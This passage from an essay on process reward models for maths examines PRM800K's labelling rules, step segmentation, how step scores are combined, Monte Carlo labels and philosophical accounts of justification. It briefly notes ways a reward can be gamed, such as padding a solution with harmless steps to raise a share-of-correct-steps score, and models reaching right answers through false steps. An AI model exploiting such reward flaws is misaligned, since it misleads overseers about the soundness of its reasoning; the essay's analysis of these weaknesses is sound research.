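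That is quick to read and sounds right. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him and could return either, so there are ten ways and the chance is 1/3, not the model's 1/6. The reward model missed the mistake. Thirty seconds is plenty of time for a reader to find it if they think of the second ball, but a step can meet the time limit without the reader thinking of it.

### Steps that are correct but add nothing

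A maximum checking time doesn't stop steps from being too small. A model could write thousands of lines that are easy to verify and never solve the problem. The "Okay" label is for steps that are reasonable and correct but redundant, such as repeating an earlier line, remarking that the problem is hard or telling the reader "Great job!"

"Okay" also covers stalling. The instructions give the example of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A solution might start by listing the small powers of 2, which end in 2, 4, 8, 6, 2, 4, 8, 6 and so on. The first few lines are "Great" because they help someone understand the problem. After a while, continuing the list only delays the observation that the digits repeat, so labellers should switch to "Okay". The instructions say they could reasonably switch anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰.

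Each line doubles the previous number, so the inference is the same size on every line, but how much the reader still has to learn changes from line to line and depends on the reader. The last digit of a power of 2 depends only on the last digit of the power before it. So once 2⁵ ends in 2, as 2¹ did, the last digits have to repeat every four powers. Since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ends in 6, as 2⁴ does. Someone who understands this needs no lines after 2⁵, while someone looking for a pattern by eye might want to see a second full cycle, which ends at 2⁸.

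The statement that n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is another unclear case. It could be "Great", because remembering the definition is the first step towards a solution, or "Okay", because everybody knows it. Under the instructions, labellers may choose either label and don't have to be completely systematic about such cases.

Working out 2² is clearly progress and working out 2⁵⁰ is clearly stalling, but no particular power marks the change. Two careful labellers can therefore disagree about 2⁷ without either making a mistake. The researchers could have removed the disagreement by choosing a cut-off, say 2⁸, but that would have helped only with this problem.

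The vagueness of the thirty-second limit matters more. With 2⁷, a labeller chooses between "Great" and "Okay", which Lightman and colleagues eventually treated as the same. But if one labeller needs 25 seconds to check a line and another needs 50, the first may label it "Great" and the second "Bad", and in phase 2 a "Bad" also ended the labelling of that solution.

### A missing case

When a solution omits a case, PRM800K's labellers reject its last line, much as the Hard2Verify annotators did. The instructions give this example for the equation x² + x = 0:

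1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0. ("Great".)
2. If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0. ("Great", or perhaps "Okay", because it creates some confusion about what to do if x is 0.)
3. Answer: x = −1. ("Bad".)

The last line is "Bad" because 0 is also a solution. The size rule wouldn't catch this, since a labeller can check each line in a few seconds and line 2 is true as it stands. The instructions therefore add a rule that the last step is good only if the whole solution is complete.

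In a second version, the task seems to be to prove that the solutions are integers. The model shows that −1 is an integer and writes "QED" without mentioning 0. This is also "Bad" because the argument doesn't establish the claim, even though the claim is true. If the model adds that 0 is also an integer, every line is good.

### Two accounts of "neutral"

In phase 1, once a labeller had rated the alternatives, the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps that were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. They solved this in phase 2 by generating each solution in full before anyone labelled it.

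The PRM800K paper explains the "neutral" label in two ways. In the main text, the label indicates ambiguity: the step may be subtly misleading, or it may be a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step is all of these and also makes progress.

These ideas differ, because a harmless restatement of the problem is not ambiguous, and a subtly misleading step is arguably not appropriate or reasonable. The labellers' instructions mostly match the appendix, but they include examples of both kinds of step. Stating the definition of n! is harmless, while dividing by x "if x is not 0" might confuse a reader about the case where x is 0.

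The main text and the appendix also differ about step size. The main text says a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. Only the appendix implies that a correct step can be labeled negative because it is hard to verify. Someone who reads only the main text could easily assume that every negative label in PRM800K marks an error.

To use the reward model, the researchers had to decide whether neutral steps should count for or against a solution. When they multiplied the step scores, the model chose the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems if neutral counted as positive and 77.4% if it counted as negative. The difference is four problems out of 500, which is too small to show how labellers had understood "neutral". The researchers counted neutral as positive, which is sensible for harmless restatements but means the reward model doesn't directly penalise stalling, even though the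 labels distinguish it from progress.

### One labelled solution

A sample record published with the dataset shows how a labeller applied the rules. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Since 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵, and 20! contains eighteen factors of 2 but only four factors of 5, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000. The model wrote a solution with 16 steps that ended in 320,000, and the labeller rated the first three:

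| Step | Rating |
|---|---|
| Says that it wants the largest integer that divides both numbers | Neutral |
| Proposes to factor both numbers into primes and look for common ones | Neutral |
| States that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | Negative |

The third step is easy to reject, because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The labeller then rated four alternatives. One made the same mistake and was rated negative. The other three were rated neutral. One proposed drawing a factor tree, and the other two pointed out which numbers or primes divide a factorial.

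The labeller spent 278 seconds on the whole task, an average of about 40 seconds for each of the seven ratings. The total includes time spent reading the problem, so the average doesn't show how long any single check took.

The labeller stopped at the first bad step, which saved time but left the other 13 steps of the original solution unrated. Most of those steps are correct. For example, the model works out that 20! contains 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 factors of 2.

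Another labeller could reasonably have rated the second step positive instead of neutral. Factoring both numbers is how one solves the problem, and the instructions suggest that a step that sets a direction can be "Great".

### A definition of a mistake that ignores size

A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had collected step labels without limiting the size of a step. Their annotators saw a grade-school word problem, a correct worked solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a "major mistake", meaning that the step stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The researchers then labelled all earlier steps correct, and the mistaken step and everything after it incorrect, even if a later step followed from what came before.

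On this definition, a true step can't be a mistake just because it is too large, so a solution that goes straight from the question to the right answer contains no major mistake. An annotator could also check a large step by comparing it with the worked solution, which PRM800K's labellers couldn't do. This probably made little difference on grade-school problems, whose solutions mostly have one small calculation per line, but it would matter much more on olympiad problems.

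The study compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions learned to imitate worked solutions, while others were rewarded only for correct final answers. Each version then generated 96 solutions to a problem, and the researchers selected one by taking the most common answer or using a reward model. The process reward model used 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

They measured final-answer error, the percentage of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the percentage of solutions with the right answer that contain at least one bad step. In one example of a trace error, the problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote the false step "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

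| Training | How the researchers chose a solution | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Most common answer | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Rewarded for final answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Worked solutions, then rewarded by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |

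The same system has the lowest figures in both columns, 3.4% and 12.7%. It started by imitating worked solutions, but its reward model learned only from final answers.

The ranges are wide because two raters often disagreed about the same solution. The lower number includes only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the higher number includes those in which either did. For the best system, the lower number is zero because whenever one rater found a mistake in a solution, the other found none.

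The ranges in the second and third rows overlap partly because each combines a strict standard with a lenient one. The figures are 2.1% and 0.5% if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8% and 6.5% if one was enough. On either standard, the system rewarded for final answers had roughly four times the error rate. The strict figures come from only about 200 solutions per system, or about four solutions against one. The study gives reasonable evidence that rewarding only final answers leaves more bad reasoning, but not enough to rank the best systems.

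The raters agreed 87% of the time about whether a whole solution was sound, but their kappa was only 0.34, because most of the solutions were sound and two raters would often agree by chance. When they had to find the first bad step in the training data, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues think kappa differed because a solution with a wrong answer usually has a clear mistake, whereas faults in a solution with a right answer are subtler. One rater objected to a blank line before the final answer in a solution the researchers would have called correct. So removing any limit on step size doesn't make step labels precise.

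### Checking a step and being justified in making it

Schechter's aliens infer that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ directly from a description of x, y, z and n. A labeller can't verify that step in thirty seconds by thinking about it or using a calculator, so under the PRM800K rule it would normally be "Bad". Schechter objects that the aliens have no support for their rule. The labeller would reject the step because a reader can't check it quickly, even if the writer had good reasons for it.

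Because labellers may search the web, one who recognised the line as Fermat's Last Theorem could confirm today that the theorem is true and mark the step "Great", at least if the problem wasn't to prove the theorem. In 1990 nobody had proved it, so the same line would have been "Bad", even though the aliens' reasons for believing it would have been the same.

The choice of numbers can change the label too. If the aliens infer that 13⁵ + 16⁵ ≠ 17⁵, a labeller can confirm it on a calculator, but not if the numbers have thousands of digits. Schechter would call both inferences leaps because the aliens use the same rule each time.

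An inference can also be justified when a reader can't check it. Schechter says that aliens who had a proof of their rule wouldn't be irresponsible to rely on it. But if an alien with a proof wrote only the usual line, a labeller would see the same text that an alien without a proof would write, and would have to give it the same label. Rejecting such a line still makes sense if the aim is to train a model to show its work, but the rejection doesn't mean that the writer's inference was unjustified.

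Schechter thinks that scientific reasoning can also contain steps that are too large, such as going from a mass of experimental data straight to a theory, even if careful thought would eventually have led to the same theory. Suppose someone sees the planets' distances from the Sun and the lengths of their years, and immediately announces that the square of the year is proportional to the cube of the distance. A reader can test this quickly. Jupiter is about 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is about 11.86 Earth years. Both 5.20³ and 11.86² are close to 141. After checking a few more planets, the reader has good evidence for the law, but the person who announced it may have been guessing.

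The thirty-second rule is therefore about whether the reader can become justified in accepting a step. This is a sensible requirement if people are to oversee a model's reasoning, since they can't rely on steps they can't check. But a lucky guess passes the rule if it is easy to confirm. Training on such labels may still discourage guessing, because guesses are often wrong and wrong steps get negative labels, but it won't do so on problems where the model's guesses are nearly always right.

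*LeanPRM* (2026) checks steps by computer and has a stricter rule about missing reasons. The researchers translate each step into the formal language Lean and label it by the result of Lean's check. Their labels mark the first step that isn't justified, even if it is true. ProcessBench, the benchmark on which they test their verifier, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. They therefore expect the verifier to flag an error earlier than the benchmark does when a step is true but unsupported.

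The number of early objections rose during training, from 158 after 532 updates to 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. This fits their explanation, but a verifier that had started objecting to sound steps would show the same pattern, and most of the rise came in the last 50 updates. To tell which happened, someone would have to read the steps the verifier objected to and check whether they lacked support.

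In *LeanPRM*, "justified" describes the support for a step, not whether the writer was responsible in making it. Using a program to check steps also removes the need for a time limit, since a computer may quickly check a step that would take a person an hour. But a step can fail because it was translated badly into Lean. *LeanPRM* audited one class of failures, found that 26 of the 30 steps were sound, and excluded failures that came from the translation. PRM800K can't be cleaned up this way because its records don't separate false steps from steps that a labeller couldn't check in time.

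## Where solutions are cut into steps and how step scores combine

PRM800K's thirty-second limit applies to the text between two line breaks, and the labellers did not choose where the breaks fell. Lightman and colleagues showed their model a few examples of the format, kept the solutions it generated that reached the right answer, and trained it on those to write each step on its own line. They did this to make the steps easy for a program to separate, not to limit each line to one inference.

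Other researchers cut solutions differently. Where they cut affects what a labeller can notice inside a step and how many scores go into the solution's total.

### Seven ways to cut a solution

Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, cut solutions at blank lines because most recent work does. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that few studies have tested ways of cutting solutions into steps, but argues that the human labelling in PRM800K suggests paragraph breaks often match the points where a solver moves to a new subgoal. The labelling is weak evidence for this, because the labellers only rated steps that the model had already separated.

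Cutting at sentences usually gives smaller steps. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at every line break and every full stop followed by a space, and joins any fragment shorter than five tokens (words or parts of words) to the step before it. *PDCR* (2026) does the same because the method is simple and makes the results comparable. Belkhiter and colleagues think sentences are too small for hard mathematics, where one step may take several sentences.

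Researchers can also prompt the model to mark its own steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, have the model put an opening and a closing tag around each self-contained piece of reasoning. In principle this keeps the sentences of one step together, but Belkhiter and colleagues warn that models make mistakes with markers they weren't trained to write.

In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cut solutions at fixed token intervals, regardless of content, then move each cut to the next line break. If this would produce too many steps, they lengthen all the steps. A paragraph that would be a whole step in a short solution can therefore be only part of a step in a long one.

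Some methods cut at cue words, which have more to do with reasoning. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, cut at the start of sentences that contain words such as "however", "thus", "so", "but" and "wait". They skip the opening of a solution, where the model usually restates the problem, and require a minimum distance between cuts. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) also uses a word list by default, and notes that such a list works only for particular languages. A writer may also make a leap in reasoning without using a cue word.

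In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) cut solutions where the model gave a low probability to the token it chose. They set the threshold so that about 2% of tokens would fall below it, citing Daniel Kahneman for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking, which is a poor reason for choosing that number. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens were line breaks, while about a fifth were inside mathematical expressions and 29% were conjunctions. Belkhiter and colleagues object that this method often splits equations and needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

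The seventh option is to use a second model to divide the solution. The model could base the divisions on what each passage contributes to the argument, but Yue and colleagues avoided this approach because a second model adds its own uncertainty.

None of these methods guarantees one inference per step. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step as the smallest unit of operation, such as a single calculation or logical deduction, but someone still has to decide what counts as one operation.

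### One solution, cut three ways

Suppose a problem asks for the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. A model writes two lines:

- n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers.
- One of the three is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so 6 always divides the product. No larger number always does, so the answer is 6.

The answer is right, but the model's solution includes no justification for the claim that no larger number works. The example n = 2 would have been enough, since n³ − n is then 6.

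If we cut at line breaks, the unsupported claim is in the same step as the good argument that 6 always divides the product. A labeller in a hurry may approve the step because most of it is fine. A careful labeller can reject it, but that label also counts against the good argument.

Cutting at sentences gives three steps, and the labeller can accept the second and reject the third. Unless the minimum distance rules out one of the cuts, cutting at cue words gives the same result here, because both sentences in the second line contain "so".

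Now suppose we cut where the model's confidence was low, and it dropped halfway through the factoring. One step ends with "n³ − n = (n − 1)" and the next begins with "n(n + 1)". The factoring is correct, but nobody can judge either half alone. The first half is false if we read it as a finished equation, since n = 2 gives 6 = 1. The second half is only an expression, so there is nothing to check until we attach it to the first. A PRM has the earlier text as input, so it can interpret the second half, but it has to score the first half without the rest of the equation.

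Liu, Lu and colleagues can tolerate such cuts because their Monte Carlo labels depend on whether a model can still reach the right answer from that point, which one can test even in the middle of an equation. A human labeller, however, needs a complete claim to judge whether a step is correct.

### Experiments that vary the size of a step

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether larger steps could help a PRM learn. They noticed that neighbouring steps often repeat each other, so they joined them in PRM800K to make extra training examples, and gave each joined step the label of its last member. They trained the PRM on joined steps first, then on single steps. At test time it scored single steps and picked the best of 8, 16, 32 or 64 solutions.

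The table shows the average percentage of problems solved under one of the paper's three training objectives. The outcome reward model is the coarsest case because it treats the whole solution as one step.

| Base model and test | Outcome reward model | Single steps | Single steps and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM-Plus | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
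| Qwen2.5-7B-MATH, GSM-Plus | 62.6 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-MATH, MATH500 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 82.6 |

Adding pairs of steps raised the average by 0.5 to 3.4 points across all three objectives. Larger groups improved results less reliably. With an objective that ranks steps against one another, adding groups of up to four did not improve results on GSM-Plus and made results on MATH500 worse than using single steps alone.

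In three of the four rows, going from whole solutions to single steps made much more difference than adding pairs. The joined steps were also additional training examples, so some of the improvement from pairs may have come from more data rather than from step size.

Giving a joined step the label of its last member can also hide a mistake. Hu and colleagues illustrate their method with a seven-step solution in which the fourth and seventh steps are wrong. If we join the steps in threes, the group of steps four to six gets the positive label of step six, even though step four is wrong. This should seldom happen in PRM800K, where labellers usually stopped at the first bad step, but it could easily happen in datasets that label every step.

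*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) joins only two steps at a time for a related reason. With three possible labels, there are 9 sequences of two labels but 81 of four, and it is unclear how to label a group with one positive, one neutral and two negative steps. Rejecting any group that contains a bad step would be simple, but a model that noticed and corrected its own mistake would then get no credit for the correction.

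Liu, Lu and colleagues kept each PRM the same and changed only where it gave scores. They used four PRMs to pick the best of 64 solutions, with scores taken either at each PRM's usual positions or at five random ones.

| PRM | Usual positions | Solved, usual | Solved, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep, Llama | Low confidence | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| AdaptiveStep, Mistral | Low confidence | 85.82% | 86.96% |
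| Math-Shepherd | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| Entropy-regularized PRM | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

No result changed by more than 1.2 points, and one PRM did better at random positions. Liu, Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their PRMs generalise well. It may also mean that the low-confidence points weren't especially good places to score. The exact position of the cuts seems to matter little for picking among finished solutions.

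Cutting solutions into fewer steps reduces the work of labelling them. Liu, Lu and colleagues cut at low-confidence points, and programs in the coding data averaged 5.7 steps for 14.4 lines. In mathematics, producing their training data took less than 70% of the resources needed for the two older PRMs' data, although some of this saving came from using fewer models or sampling fewer continuations per step.

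Very small steps create a problem for methods that reward progress. Yue and colleagues measured how much each step changed the model's chance of answering correctly if it stopped reasoning there. Most steps made no difference, because a conclusion often depends on several steps. In the example above, knowing that one factor is divisible by 3 doesn't give the answer 6 until one also knows that a factor is even. Yue and colleagues therefore also give each step a reduced share of any change that occurs over the next few steps.

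Li and colleagues found that only 4% of their steps raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.5. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to shorten the least useful steps, the average length of its solutions fell from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, so much of the original text was unnecessary. But a step that shows no immediate progress can still supply a premise that a later step needs, so the change in probability is better for finding padding than for deciding whether a step belongs in an argument.

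### A deduction task where no segmentation helped

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model must work out the price of a restaurant dish from a chain of statements that compare prices. In the other, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of "if" statements. The researchers made half of the puzzles unanswerable by removing or altering something the deduction needs, and the model is supposed to recognise when a puzzle has no answer.

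They tried cutting the reasoning at sentences, at line breaks and at explicit tags. They also tried several sources of step rewards:

- the judgement of another language model
- a program that compared intermediate values with the correct ones
- measures of the model's uncertainty

Some versions rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and others combined the two rewards. No version gave the models a useful learning signal on either kind of puzzle, at any model size.

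This is surprising, because step rewards should be especially helpful here. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and if every attempt ends in a wrong answer, they all get the same outcome reward. Step rewards could still favour the attempt that got furthest. The price puzzles also have unusually clear steps, since each step was meant to give the price of one new dish, so bad segmentation probably wasn't the only cause of the failure. Liu, Dhole and colleagues say that a suitable reward for each step was extremely hard to design, and that any plausible reward suited only one kind of puzzle. They got good results by instead adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts.

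They don't give scores for the failed versions, so it is hard to tell how badly each one did. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024), by contrast, reports that step signals significantly improved deduction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It generated logic problems together with a way of scoring each step of a response. The two studies used different models, problems and training methods, so their results don't contradict each other.

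### Multiplying scores or taking the lowest

To compare whole solutions, researchers have to turn many step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues considered two ways of doing this. If the steps of a solution have scores r₁ to rₙ, these are

$$S_{\text{prod}}=r_1 r_2\cdots r_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{\text{min}}=\min(r_1,\dots,r_n).$$

They chose the product because they wanted the probability that every step is correct. Write Cᵢ for the claim that step *i* is correct. By the chain rule of probability,

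$$P(C_1\wedge\dots\wedge C_n)=P(C_1)\,P(C_2\mid C_1)\cdots P(C_n\mid C_1\wedge\dots\wedge C_{n-1}).$$

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. PRM800K's labels fit this reading fairly well, since in phase 2 a labeller rated a step only after accepting all the steps before it.

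Suppose we now cut one step into two parts, A and B, and that the step is correct exactly when both parts are. If E says that everything before the step is correct, then

$$P(A\wedge B\mid E)=P(A\mid E)\,P(B\mid A\wedge E).$$

We might split a step with a score of 0.90 into two steps with scores of 0.96 and 0.9375, whose product is also 0.90. Cutting more finely doesn't change the product, as long as the scores stay coherent in this way and each part can be correct or incorrect. An unfinished equation such as "n³ − n = (n − 1)" doesn't meet the second condition.

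The minimum, by contrast, can rise when a step is cut. Here it goes from 0.90 to 0.9375 if the other steps all score higher. It can never fall, because neither part can be less probable than both together. If we cut the step into ten equally risky parts, each scores about 0.99, although there is still a 10% chance of a mistake somewhere. So if a PRM's scores are coherent, ranking solutions by their lowest score favours those cut into smaller steps.

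Real PRMs can create the opposite problem. A coherent PRM would give a score of 1 to a line that can't be wrong if the earlier lines are right. But in the standard formula that Zheng and colleagues give, a score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each extra step lowers the product at least slightly. Suppose that every harmless step scores 0.99:

| Number of steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
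| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 95 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 469 | 0.009 | 0.99 |

Ten harmless steps lower the score by about 10%, and fifty lower it by about 40%. The last two rows use real solution lengths. Belkhiter and colleagues cut the solutions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at blank lines and counted an average of 95 steps on MATH problems and 469 on problems from the AIME, a harder competition. For a 469-step solution to score 0.9, its steps would need to average about 0.9998, which would require an extremely well-calibrated PRM.

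In the PRM800K experiments, it hardly mattered whether step scores were combined by taking their product or their minimum. When neutral steps counted as positive, switching from the product to the minimum lowered the share of problems solved from 78.2% to 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When neutral steps counted as negative, the minimum reached 77.8%, slightly better than the product. Lightman and colleagues say that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps. The bias may have been slight because they compared solutions to the same problem, which often have similar lengths, and because GPT-4's solutions were much shorter than those of later reasoning models.

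The two methods can still rank solutions in opposite orders. Suppose one solution has ten steps that each score 0.8, and another has nine steps that score 1 and one that scores 0.75. The minimum ranks the first higher, by 0.8 to 0.75. But if the scores are coherent, the first has only an 11% chance of being entirely correct, and the second has a 75% chance. The minimum makes sense for finding a solution's weakest step, but it ignores the other doubtful steps.

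*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a third method, the share of steps that are correct, and in some experiments combines it with a reward for the final answer. This share is easy to inflate by adding harmless steps. If one of five steps is wrong, the solution scores 0.8, but adding fifteen harmless steps raises the score to 0.95.

The product can also fall when a solution becomes more trustworthy. If a model solves an equation and then substitutes the answer back to check it, the extra lines lower the product, even though a successful check is a good reason to believe the answer. The product estimates whether every step is correct, not whether the answer is. Belkhiter and colleagues found that models that solved a problem had, on average, reached the answer within the first third of their steps, and that much of what they wrote afterward was verification. In a 95-step solution whose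 steps all score 0.99, the product is about 0.73 after 31 steps and 0.38 at the end.

### Doubt in long chains of reasoning

Philosophers also disagree about how a long chain of small steps affects confidence. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in about 1628, René Descartes worried that nobody can hold a long deduction in mind at once, so a person who reaches the end relies on memory for the beginning. He recommended going through the steps repeatedly, until one can pass from the first to the last so quickly that one relies on memory for almost nothing.

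Descartes's remedy turns many small steps into something close to one large one. It may help a person see how an argument fits together, but it isn't a good way to find mistakes, because someone who has learned to go through a proof quickly can easily miss an error each time.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that even the simplest addition is only very probable. He reasoned that nobody is completely certain of the total of a long column of figures, yet that total comes from many additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. His argument reverses the calculation in the table above. If we are only 61% sure of a result after fifty equally risky steps, we can't be more than about 99% sure of each step.

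Hume also argued that because a person's estimate of their own reliability is uncertain, and so is their estimate of that uncertainty, each new doubt must reduce their confidence until nothing is left. This part of his argument is much less convincing, because if I think I make mistakes 1% of the time but I'm unsure of the figure, the true rate might be lower or higher. Likewise, uncertainty about a PRM's calibration is no reason to multiply its scores by further fractions.

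Schechter applies the worry about long chains to justification in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013). He imagines someone who starts from a single justified belief and competently makes an enormous number of small deductions. After so many, the person ought to suspect a mistake somewhere, so they shouldn't believe the conclusion, even though they haven't made one. But if every competent deduction from a justified belief produced another justified belief, the last belief would be justified too. Schechter concludes that a person can competently deduce a conclusion from a justified belief without being justified in believing that conclusion.

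The reply I prefer is that justification comes in degrees and each deduction loses a tiny amount of it. That fits the product of coherent scores, and it explains why nobody can point to the deduction at which the chain went wrong. One could reply instead that someone who has reasoned perfectly is justified in believing the conclusion, and that the suspicion is misleading. I find this hard to accept of a person who knows how often people make mistakes in long calculations.

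High confidence is the kind of feature that Schechter's paper on small steps called for, since a long chain can lack it even if every inference in the chain has it. But accumulated doubt can't explain why the aliens' use of Fermat's Last Theorem is a leap, because they make only one inference. Long chains and large inferences are different sources of risk, and replacing one large inference with a hundred small ones removes some of the risk that comes from size but adds some that comes from length.

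How fast confidence in a solution should fall as steps are added depends on whether the possible mistakes are independent. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all fifty steps are right is 61%. But if the only possible mistake is misreading the problem at the start, and the chance of that is 1%, the whole solution has a 99% chance of being right however many steps follow. A coherent PRM would count the risk of misreading once and then score the later steps at 1. One could test a real PRM by grouping solutions by length and comparing the products of their step scores with the proportion of solutions in each group that people find free of mistakes.

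## Automated step labels and what they take a good step to be

A PRM learns whatever its labels measure, so its scores can be coherent and still not show whether a step is sound. People labelled PRM800K by reading each step, and a step had to be quick to check. Most later datasets are too large for that, so researchers have programs label the steps. A program can continue the solution from a step many times and count the right answers, have a language model judge the step, or run a theorem prover. The choice of method affects how a correct but unjustified step is labelled.

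### Counting the continuations that succeed

A Monte Carlo label comes from what happens after a step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Their algorithm needs only problems with known answers:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a model, which they call the completer, finish the solution N times.
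3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Turn the results into a label.

If the completer's answers are a₁ to a_N and the correct answer is a*, the hard and soft labels are

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j=a^*\text{ for at least one }j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of }j\text{ with }a_j=a^*}{N}.$$

With N = 8, they labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators. On competition problems, a PRM trained on these labels chose better solutions than one trained on PRM800K. They think this was partly because they had four times as much data and partly because PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4, which writes differently from the models they were testing. They also used the PRM to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%.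 With rewards from an outcome reward model, the score rose to 81.8%.

### A lucky leap and a useless truth

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, and the problem asks for the probability of an even number of heads. The answer is 1/2. One solution begins:

- An even number of heads is exactly as likely as an odd number.

This is true, because whatever the first nine tosses are, the tenth is equally likely to make the total even or odd. But the solution doesn't give that reason, and the writer may just have thought that there are two possibilities, so each must have probability 1/2. Another solution begins:

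- There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails, so we can list them all and count.

This is also true, but a model that starts listing 1,024 sequences will probably lose its place. Suppose all eight continuations of the first solution reach the right answer, and only two continuations of the second do.

| First step | Right answers | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd are equally likely | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
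| List all 1,024 sequences | 2 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |

The two steps get the same hard label, but the unexplained one gets a soft label four times as high. Neither label reflects the missing reason. Soft labels may even favour leaps, because little can go wrong after a step that jumps most of the way to the right answer.

Some researchers compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write tests that expose bugs in programs. They count a step as good if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it. If five of eight continuations succeeded before either coin step, the leap would pass with a ratio of 1.6, and the plan to list every sequence would fail with a ratio of 0.4.

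This rule is also very noisy with so few continuations, because losing a single success out of eight is enough to fail a step. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged at one half will still fail about 40% of the time by luck.

### Prospects of success and reliability

Monte Carlo labels resemble the reliability account of justification, on which an inference is justified if its pattern doesn't lead from truth to falsehood. Neither depends on whether the writer had a reason for the step. If Schechter's aliens used Fermat's Last Theorem to solve a problem, their step would probably score 8 out of 8, and their rule is perfectly reliable. So a philosopher who rejects the reliability account because of the aliens should also reject Monte Carlo labels as a measure of justification.

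But a Monte Carlo label rates one step in one problem, so it doesn't measure how reliable a pattern of inference is across many cases. Take ten tosses of a fair coin. "There are two possibilities, so each has probability 1/2" gives the right answer for an even number of heads but the wrong answer for exactly five heads, which has probability 252/1,024, or about 1/4. A reliabilist would reject the pattern in both problems, but a Monte Carlo label would reward it in the first. A PRM trained on both problems might learn to give the pattern low scores, but only if it can identify the pattern from the text.

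Monte Carlo labels also depend on how good the completer is. If each continuation independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of a positive hard label is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

For *q* = 0.1, the chance of a positive label is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with sixty-four. The formula has no term for whether the step is correct, so a false step from which the completer recovers one time in ten is as likely to be labeled positive as a sound step in a problem that the completer solves one time in ten.

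This may explain a result in *Math-Shepherd*. Wang, Li and colleagues checked the automated labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with more, which the researchers attribute to false positives. The soft labels became more accurate with more continuations. The labels were much worse when the completer hadn't been trained on the questions.

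Like Monte Carlo labelling, Enoch and Schechter's account of basic methods appeals to success, but it also requires that the thinker can't do without the method. Eight successful continuations show that a step can be part of a successful solution, but they don't show that anyone needs it. Testing for that would require measuring how often the model succeeds without the step.

### How Monte Carlo labels compare with human labels

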